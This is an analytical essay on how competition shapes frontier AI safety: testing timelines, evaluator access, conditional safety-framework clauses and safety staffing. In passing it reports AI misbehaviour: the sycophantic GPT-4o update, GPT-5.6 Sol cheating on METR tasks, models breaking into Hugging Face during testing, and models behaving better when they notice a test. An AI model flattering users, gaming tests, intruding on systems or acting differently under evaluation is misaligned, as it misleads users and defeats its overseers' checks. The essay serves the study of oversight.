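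Eight sources are a lot for a newspaper story, but they were anonymous, and readers can't tell how typical they were. At least one outside group, METR, had more time with o3. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that METR could track companies' internal work. It had two or three weeks with the model; accounts differ. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR still called this "a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model.

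GPT-4 is also hard to compare with later models because its testers were looking at a new kind of system and had to work out what to look for, whereas o3's testers could start with existing questions and tools. Testing time would therefore probably have fallen somewhat even without competition. Such a large fall is harder to explain this way, particularly because o3 was more capable and so had more abilities to check.

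### The testing times on record

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected testing times from system cards and evaluators' reports. The table combines some of these with figures from other sources. Stated times for 2026 are scarce. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described its access in some detail but gave no dates for the work. The main evidence for this year comes from unnamed testers who spoke to a reporter in July for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

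| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Unnamed | 6 months | Financial Times, via TechBriefly |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 (April 2025) | Unnamed | Under a week | Financial Times, via TechBriefly |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (system card) or 3 weeks (METR) | miclchen |
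| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Unnamed | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | METR |
| Several models (2026) | Unnamed | Sometimes days, where testers used to get weeks | Axios |

METR's testing time rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, so testing times have not fallen steadily since GPT-4. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that increased access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of earlier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. OpenAI still had little time to act on the results. METR sent it an interim report on 1 August, according to an online comment by METR staff member Lucas Sato, and OpenAI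 released the model on 7 August.

Of the times stated in the table, only GPT-4's six months reaches 20 business days. The European code dates from July 2025, so the earlier tests can't be held to it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out two months after it.

No company publishes a full series of testing times, so any trend is hard to establish. Half the rows concern METR, a small organisation that tests mainly for a model's ability to act on its own and not, for example, for help with biological weapons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited, so an evaluator's own shortage of staff can also shorten a test. All these figures are for outside testers. A company's own staff may have tested a model for months before anyone else saw it, or may have been just as rushed.

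### System cards that arrived late

A deadline can also leave less time to write up results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its model card (its term for a system card) about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Google may have finished testing on time and been late only in writing up the results, so a late card does not prove that the tests were late. But customers were using the model before anyone outside Google could check what the tests had covered, so outsiders would have found any serious gap too late to affect the launch. A late report can still be a good one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared how three developers described their tests for chemical and biological dangers. They chose reports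 from that spring that were among the most detailed, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

System cards published on time can also lack detail. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card for GPT-6 Astra gave almost no detail about how OpenAI had run its internal hallucination test. The card didn't even give the number of questions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's review.

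The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the one that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's update did well on standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. Managers had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and they chose to release the update, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

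The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even when the measurements looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to offer some new versions to volunteers first.

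OpenAI's account of this case mentions neither a deadline nor a competitor, although critics often cite it as an example of rushing. The case better illustrates the problem of measurement. As in the call centre, a number that everyone could see outweighed a worry that nobody had measured. The number also mattered commercially, because a model that users like sells better. Running the same tests for longer would probably have produced the same good results, but more days of conversation with the model might have turned a vague feeling into a definite objection.

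### What testers get in 2026

Axios heard complaints in July 2026 about limited access to models as well as limited time. Companies often make several groups of evaluators share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. The groups quickly reach the cap and can't run large tests before the launch.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 attempts at a task, and testers are capped at 500 attempts a day. The chance that they never see the behavior is 70% after one week and 25% after four weeks. Quadrupling the cap would help as much as the three extra weeks, so a company that can't move its launch date could still make testers much more likely to see the behavior.

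Tests are also becoming more expensive, because harder tasks take more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test, in which a model would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

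Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said deadlines are short, access is limited and tests are costly because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator that annoys a company could lose access to its next model, and a company that wants a quick launch can choose evaluators who don't complain. Chan's explanation is plausible, but it comes from one person, and evaluators who softened a report to keep their access would be unlikely to admit it.

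Evaluators' contracts give companies a good deal of power. Excerpts that OpenAI published require evaluators to get its written approval before they publish findings about unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. It also offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR takes no payment from companies but accepts access to their models and free use of them, as it explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

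According to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, and that both sides informally understood the review to be a check for confidential information. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

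Companies can also ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 449 reports published since March 2023. Its researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk and looked for a specific public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that it linked to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings (86%). Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the true rate of neglect is probably lower, but outsiders can't tell which problems were fixed.

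### Whether more days would help

OpenAI defends shorter tests mainly by pointing to automation. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company has built automated tests that can "keep up with" faster releases. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini describes one kind, in which the model receives harmful requests and a program grades whether the answers break OpenAI's rules. In the made-up example, software that runs four times as many attempts a day is as good as having four times as many days. This is a strong defence where testers already know what they are looking for, but a weak one for a problem like the GPT-4o update, for which nobody had built a test.

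Automated scores also need people to interpret them. METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR considered none of its estimates reliable. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. Somebody has to read what the model did, decide what counts as cheating and build tasks that are harder to cheat on, and a program can't yet be trusted to do all of this in a few days.

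A second defence is that companies can continue testing after launch by releasing a model to a few users, watching what happens and withdrawing it if necessary. UK AISI also recommends testing after release, for example when a company gives a model new tools. OpenAI spotted the sycophancy within days and took about one more day to reverse the update. But the A/B test had also been a small release, and its users liked the model. Withdrawing a model also doesn't help once it has given someone advice on a biological weapon.

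The third defence, that days are a poor measure of quality, is partly right. A test's result depends heavily on the harness, the set of tools and instructions around the model. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. A month of testing with the standard harness would have badly underestimated the model. Charnock and colleagues agree that better access can partly make up for a short deadline. For instance, evaluators need fewer attempts to get a reliable result if they can see the probabilities behind a model's answers.

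Building a good harness takes time. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, and often find only the obvious weaknesses. They also note that company staff must supervise longer tests and that the launch may have to wait. The number of testing days therefore gives a rough idea of how much testers could have done, but it is a poor measure of how well they did it. Even long, careful testing has limits, and UK AISI thinks the science is too young for outside evaluators to certify that a system is safe.

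### Harm before release

Some evaluators think the argument over the last few weeks of testing before a release misses a larger danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a thief could steal a model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against its developers' wishes during training or internal use. A test just before launch would come too late for all of these. METR still considers such tests necessary, but wants companies to check for dangerous abilities before their own staff use a model widely.

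The argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Axios reported. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught the incident, which happened much earlier in development. Testers who see only the finished model also can't judge the company's own monitoring, and the model may notice it is being tested and behave better.

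This weakens the case for simply adding weeks at the end, but not the claim about incentives, because earlier testing also takes staff, computing power and access that a company in a hurry would rather use elsewhere.

In September 2026, frontier developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed this but warned that it may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings do not affect decisions. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

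OpenAI made its first arrangements in November, when it signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Under one of the agreements, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, far longer than any outside test in the table since GPT-4. They will study models during training and internal use, within agreed limits on what they can see. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let them explain those limits publicly.

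## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

More testing time helps only if a bad result can stop a launch. Companies specify in their safety frameworks which results would do so. A promise to stop is expensive to keep when competitors have made no such promise, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by including terms in their frameworks that depend on what competitors do.

### What a framework commits a company to

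OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) commits the company to tracking three kinds of ability in its models: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches "High" for biological weapons if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself with the right equipment. OpenAI won't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, or it must halt work on the model.

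OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A group of its leaders studies the test results and makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Companies can also change their own rules, and Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

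Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy matched each level of capability with a set of protections. If a model was about to reach the next level and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

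*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's policy contained an exception from the beginning. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer, even one that was not a bad actor, had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

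The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise and divided Anthropic's safety measures into two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second covers stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against people who want to make chemical or biological weapons, including filters and controls on who can use a model without those filters. But security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

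Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Four small revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4, in July, revised the one for automated research. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

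### The three scenarios

The three competitor clauses are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

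In the first scenario, Anthropic has built a highly capable model or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It then has to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, meaning that every one that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic must then do at least as much as they do to reduce risk, and delay until it can.

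In the third scenario, which can arise at any level of capability, a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

None of these scenarios covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case Anthropic has no lead and its competitors aren't all careful, so the appendix doesn't require any delay. Critics worry most about this situation. The first scenario also resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. If Anthropic were four months ahead, it could spend at most four months on extra safety work before the duty to delay lapsed.

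The first two scenarios were hypothetical until 10 November 2026, when Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned stock market listing. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The filing doesn't name the future models or give a date for them. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

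### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI's clause, under the heading "Marginal risk", applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but only if it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it.

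Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 out of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a competitor's stop only 60. OpenAI could relax its filters until they stopped, say, 70, if it thought that people seeking such help would just use the other model. The least careful developer therefore determines how far OpenAI could relax its filters. But two companies with this clause couldn't keep weakening their filters in response to each other, because the less careful one couldn't use the clause to justify weakening its own.

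Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When its reviewers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment.

Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar point about security, calling it "a collective-action problem". It argued that one company's precautions against model theft do society much less good if other developers don't protect their models too, and it urged developers to work towards common standards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has since replaced the framework it introduced then. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, the new version is an improvement but still relies on the company's own judgment,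 with little accountability to outsiders.

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also have frameworks, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes both among the twelve it compares. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning impossible to cause in the same way without frontier AI.

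| Company and date | Condition about competitors | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | It may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, and presses the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors are demonstrably careful | It must delay until its safeguards are good enough |
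| OpenAI, 2025 | A developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, on three conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar security | It expects its own security to do less good, and urges common standards |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in August 2026 that the company would change its framework. One of the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

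In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so by 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by early December, so nobody outside the company knows whether it will keep the competitor clause.

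### The case for conditions

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. If its competitors continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The careful company would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

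Safety work can make a company fall behind rivals that skip it. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring its most capable models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. A competitor that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power for something else.

But the argument works only if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it. In Gan's model, where the companies are identical, a company that slows down alone still makes the world somewhat safer. A pause does more harm than good only if having the careful company at the front makes everyone else safer in some way.

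Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that a company can push its rivals toward safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and other companies can adopt them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says soon become much more interested in that practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, which makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the extra speed.

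The second argument is about honesty. If crossing a threshold means a long and costly pause, a company has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't crossed. Test results are often ambiguous enough to support that decision. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this problem as a reason for the 2026 rewrite.

Events before and after the rewrite fit the argument quite well. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks. In early February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished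 the threshold. In November, when crossing the new threshold no longer meant an automatic halt, Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had crossed it.

This doesn't prove that the lighter burden made Anthropic more candid. Its models had improved a great deal by November, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about anything important. But the contrast is what one would expect if burdensome thresholds discourage companies from admitting they have reached them.

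### The marginal risk argument

A company can also defend a release by arguing that its model adds little danger to a world that already contains similar models. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. The analysis compares a world that includes the company's model to one that doesn't, and treats the risk from everyone else's models as given.

Suppose five companies each have one model in use, and each model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently of the others. With only four of the models in use, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The fifth raises it to 22.6%. Its maker can truthfully say that it adds only about 4 percentage points to a risk that was already high. Each of the other companies can say the same about its own model, even though the five models together create the entire 22.6% risk.

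The argument also gets easier to make as other companies' models become more dangerous. If each of the other four models had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the company's own model would raise the total risk from 59% to 61%. Its marginal risk would be half what it was before, even though the model itself would be just as dangerous.

Marginal risk can understate the danger when an attacker needs only one unsafe model. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 1% if every model has good safeguards and 10% if at least one doesn't, and two companies release models without safeguards. Either company can point out that adding safeguards to its own model would change nothing, because the attacker would use the other one. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the two together raise the chance of a successful attack by 9 percentage points.

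The reasoning is sound for one company that can't influence any other. It fails if every company follows it, because each treats a risk as unavoidable when another could avoid it. It is also hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top. If Anthropic's good practices spread to its competitors, its bad ones should too, and a calculation that holds the competitors' behaviour fixed would leave that out.

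One remedy is to measure danger against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A competitor's latest release therefore can't make a model look harmless by comparison. It can affect only what the company does once a model has crossed the threshold.

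Anthropic has also made the argument harder to use quietly. If the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, its risk report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy need to approve it.

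### Objections to competitor clauses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with one another, so each can cite the others when its safety promises depend on what rivals do. Suppose two companies each promise to be careful once they have strong evidence that the other is. If both start out careful, both stay careful, but if both start out careless, neither ever has to change. This is the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both stable. A conditional promise can help keep careful companies careful, but for careless companies to change, one has to become careful before the other does.

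The company also judges its own competitors, usually on poor information. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the evidence to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. Competition makes that evidence harder to get. According to Zinner, Anthropic removed details from its reports on AI-assisted research because they could help other developers move faster. Its competitors have the same reason for secrecy, so the evidence each company needs to trust the others is often what the others most want to hide. OpenAI's clause at least obliges it to share information if it lowers its safeguards.

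A company's own models aren't much easier to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, just under the doubling needed to cross the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

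Anthropic had revised the definition a week before that date to specify that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It said the threshold should capture progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That reason is sensible, but a company has a lot of freedom if it can change a threshold a week before assessing whether it has met it.

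The most damaging objection is that these promises bind a company only when keeping them would do it little harm. Anthropic must delay if it is comfortably ahead or if its competitors are being careful too, and in both cases a delay would hurt it relatively little. When a delay would hurt it more, the policy leaves the decision to the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) came to a similar view of the company's October filing, concluding that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own and that it expected to lose to its competitors if it failed to build AI that improves itself.

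A month after Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic did more than its policy appeared to require. It paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy's clauses set only a minimum. Outsiders couldn't have predicted the pause from them, and can't use them to hold Anthropic to that decision.

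### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have shown everyone that Anthropic took the danger seriously. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was too high and then justified a release anyway, that would have much less effect.

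They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the accompanying new openness. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models.

Comparing the alternatives changed their minds. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Anthropic offered a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use, and no other frontier developer explained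 its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Their argument is persuasive if the old promise was already empty, but weaker if it still had some influence. A commitment that a company would be embarrassed to break can affect a close decision, even if everyone suspects the company would eventually give way. Nobody can now find out how Anthropic would have behaved under the old policy in November 2026.

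Williams and Freund said that the final verdict would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. The early signs from Anthropic are fairly good. METR reviewed part of the August risk report with access to an unredacted copy, although Anthropic hadn't yet declared that its models had crossed the threshold that can make outside review compulsory. METR also published its disagreement about whether they had crossed it.

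They also demanded that Anthropic push harder for laws that bind every AI company, if being careful alone means losing too much ground to rivals. In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Amodei went further and outlined legislation with compulsory testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under such a law, Anthropic would no longer have to guess whether its competitors were being careful before deciding how careful to be.

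## How hiring, pay and computing power favour capability work

A company can keep its safety promises only if it gives enough people and computing power to safety work. Critics say both tend to go to capability work, because its results are easier to see and rival companies pay well for the people who produce them. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in jobs outside AI.

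### Paying for what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied cases where an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure some better than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

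The simplest version of the model has one task. A worker puts in effort t, each unit of which is worth 1 to the employer. The employer sees only a measured result, which equals t plus random noise with variance v. The worker gets a fixed salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of the measured result. Effort costs the worker the equivalent of ct²/2 in money, so each unit is harder than the last, and c sets how steeply the cost rises. The worker adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at t = b/c.

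A larger bonus brings more effort, but it also makes pay depend more on luck. A worker who dislikes risk needs compensation for this. In the model the compensation is rb²v/2, where r is the strength of the dislike. The employer and the worker then have this much to share:

b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²v/2

The first term is the value of the effort, the second is its cost to the worker, and the third is the cost of the risk. The total is largest when

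b = 1/(1 + rcv).

If r and c are both 1, the bonus is 0.8 for a precise measure (v = 0.25) and 0.2 for a noisy one (v = 4). Since c is 1, the worker's effort equals the bonus in each case.

Work on a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do, is like the first case. A researcher changes the training method, runs the test and sees whether the score goes up. Preventing accidents is more like the second, because a year without an accident may be due to good safety work or to luck. Even if both kinds of work were equally valuable, an employer using this formula would offer four times the bonus for benchmark gains and get four times the effort. The numbers are invented, but the noisier task gets the smaller bonus for any values of r and c.

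### When the tasks compete for the same hours

The gap can grow when one person does both tasks. Suppose that each unit of benchmark work displaces half a unit of safety work, and that the employer can't measure safety work at all. Without a bonus, the researcher would still do 0.4 units of safety work because she thinks it matters. With the other numbers as before, the best bonus for benchmark gains is about 0.42, roughly half what it was. At that bonus, she does 0.29 units of benchmark work and 0.25 units of safety work. If the employer still pays the full 0.8, she does 0.8 units of benchmark work and no safety work.

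The best bonus falls further as safety becomes more valuable. If a unit of safety work is worth twice as much as a unit of benchmark work, the employer should pay no bonus, because it would lose as much on safety as it gained on the benchmark.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries even when they could measure part of the work. Homeowners, for instance, rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. A builder in a hurry might skimp on attention to detail, which the owner can't measure.

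The model doesn't show by itself that AI companies neglect safety, because an employer that valued safety enough would limit its bonuses for capability work. But its competitors can also see a researcher's benchmark results and offer her more money for them. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) found in *Bonus Culture* that competition for talented workers can push employers into bonuses that draw effort away from tasks such as risk management. An employer that kept its pay flat would lose its best people to competitors that offered such bonuses.

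Employers can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, with stronger incentives in the first. AI companies do something similar when they set up separate safety teams, whose members don't have to choose between preventing accidents and raising a score. But managers still decide how many people and how much computing power each team gets, and a capability team can usually show them clearer results.

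### What companies pay

The largest offers have gone to people known for making models more capable. In June 2025, Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had been offered that much. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most chatbots. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

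Pay for top AI researchers is high because they are scarce. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes an experienced technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but the essay puts pay for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more.

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That salary is about a ninth of a standout researcher's pay, but it leaves out the value of the shares, while the researcher's figure covers the whole package. A fair test would compare two people of similar seniority at the same company, and companies don't publish those figures. The offers show that a few capability researchers can command enormous sums, but not that ordinary safety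 researchers earn less than their capability counterparts at the same company.

### How many people work on safety

The best-known count of safety staff comes from Olson (2026), a March Bloomberg column titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of the more than 11,000 people employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or about 3.4%. Olson called her count a rough estimate.

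Mentat points out that Olson did not disclose her counting method or define "safety". A count could include or leave out any of alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, staff who deal with abusive users, and policy staff. In the breakdown, OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of the safety staff and xAI two or three, which would leave only about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the four, so either its reputation is misleading or the count missed many people whose jobs are partly about safety.

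The total of 11,000 also includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants. If a third of the total did research, the 373 safety staff would be equivalent to about 10% of the researchers, which is still a small minority but three times the published share. Olson's figure is therefore good evidence that few employees work only on safety, but it does not reliably show how companies divide their research effort.

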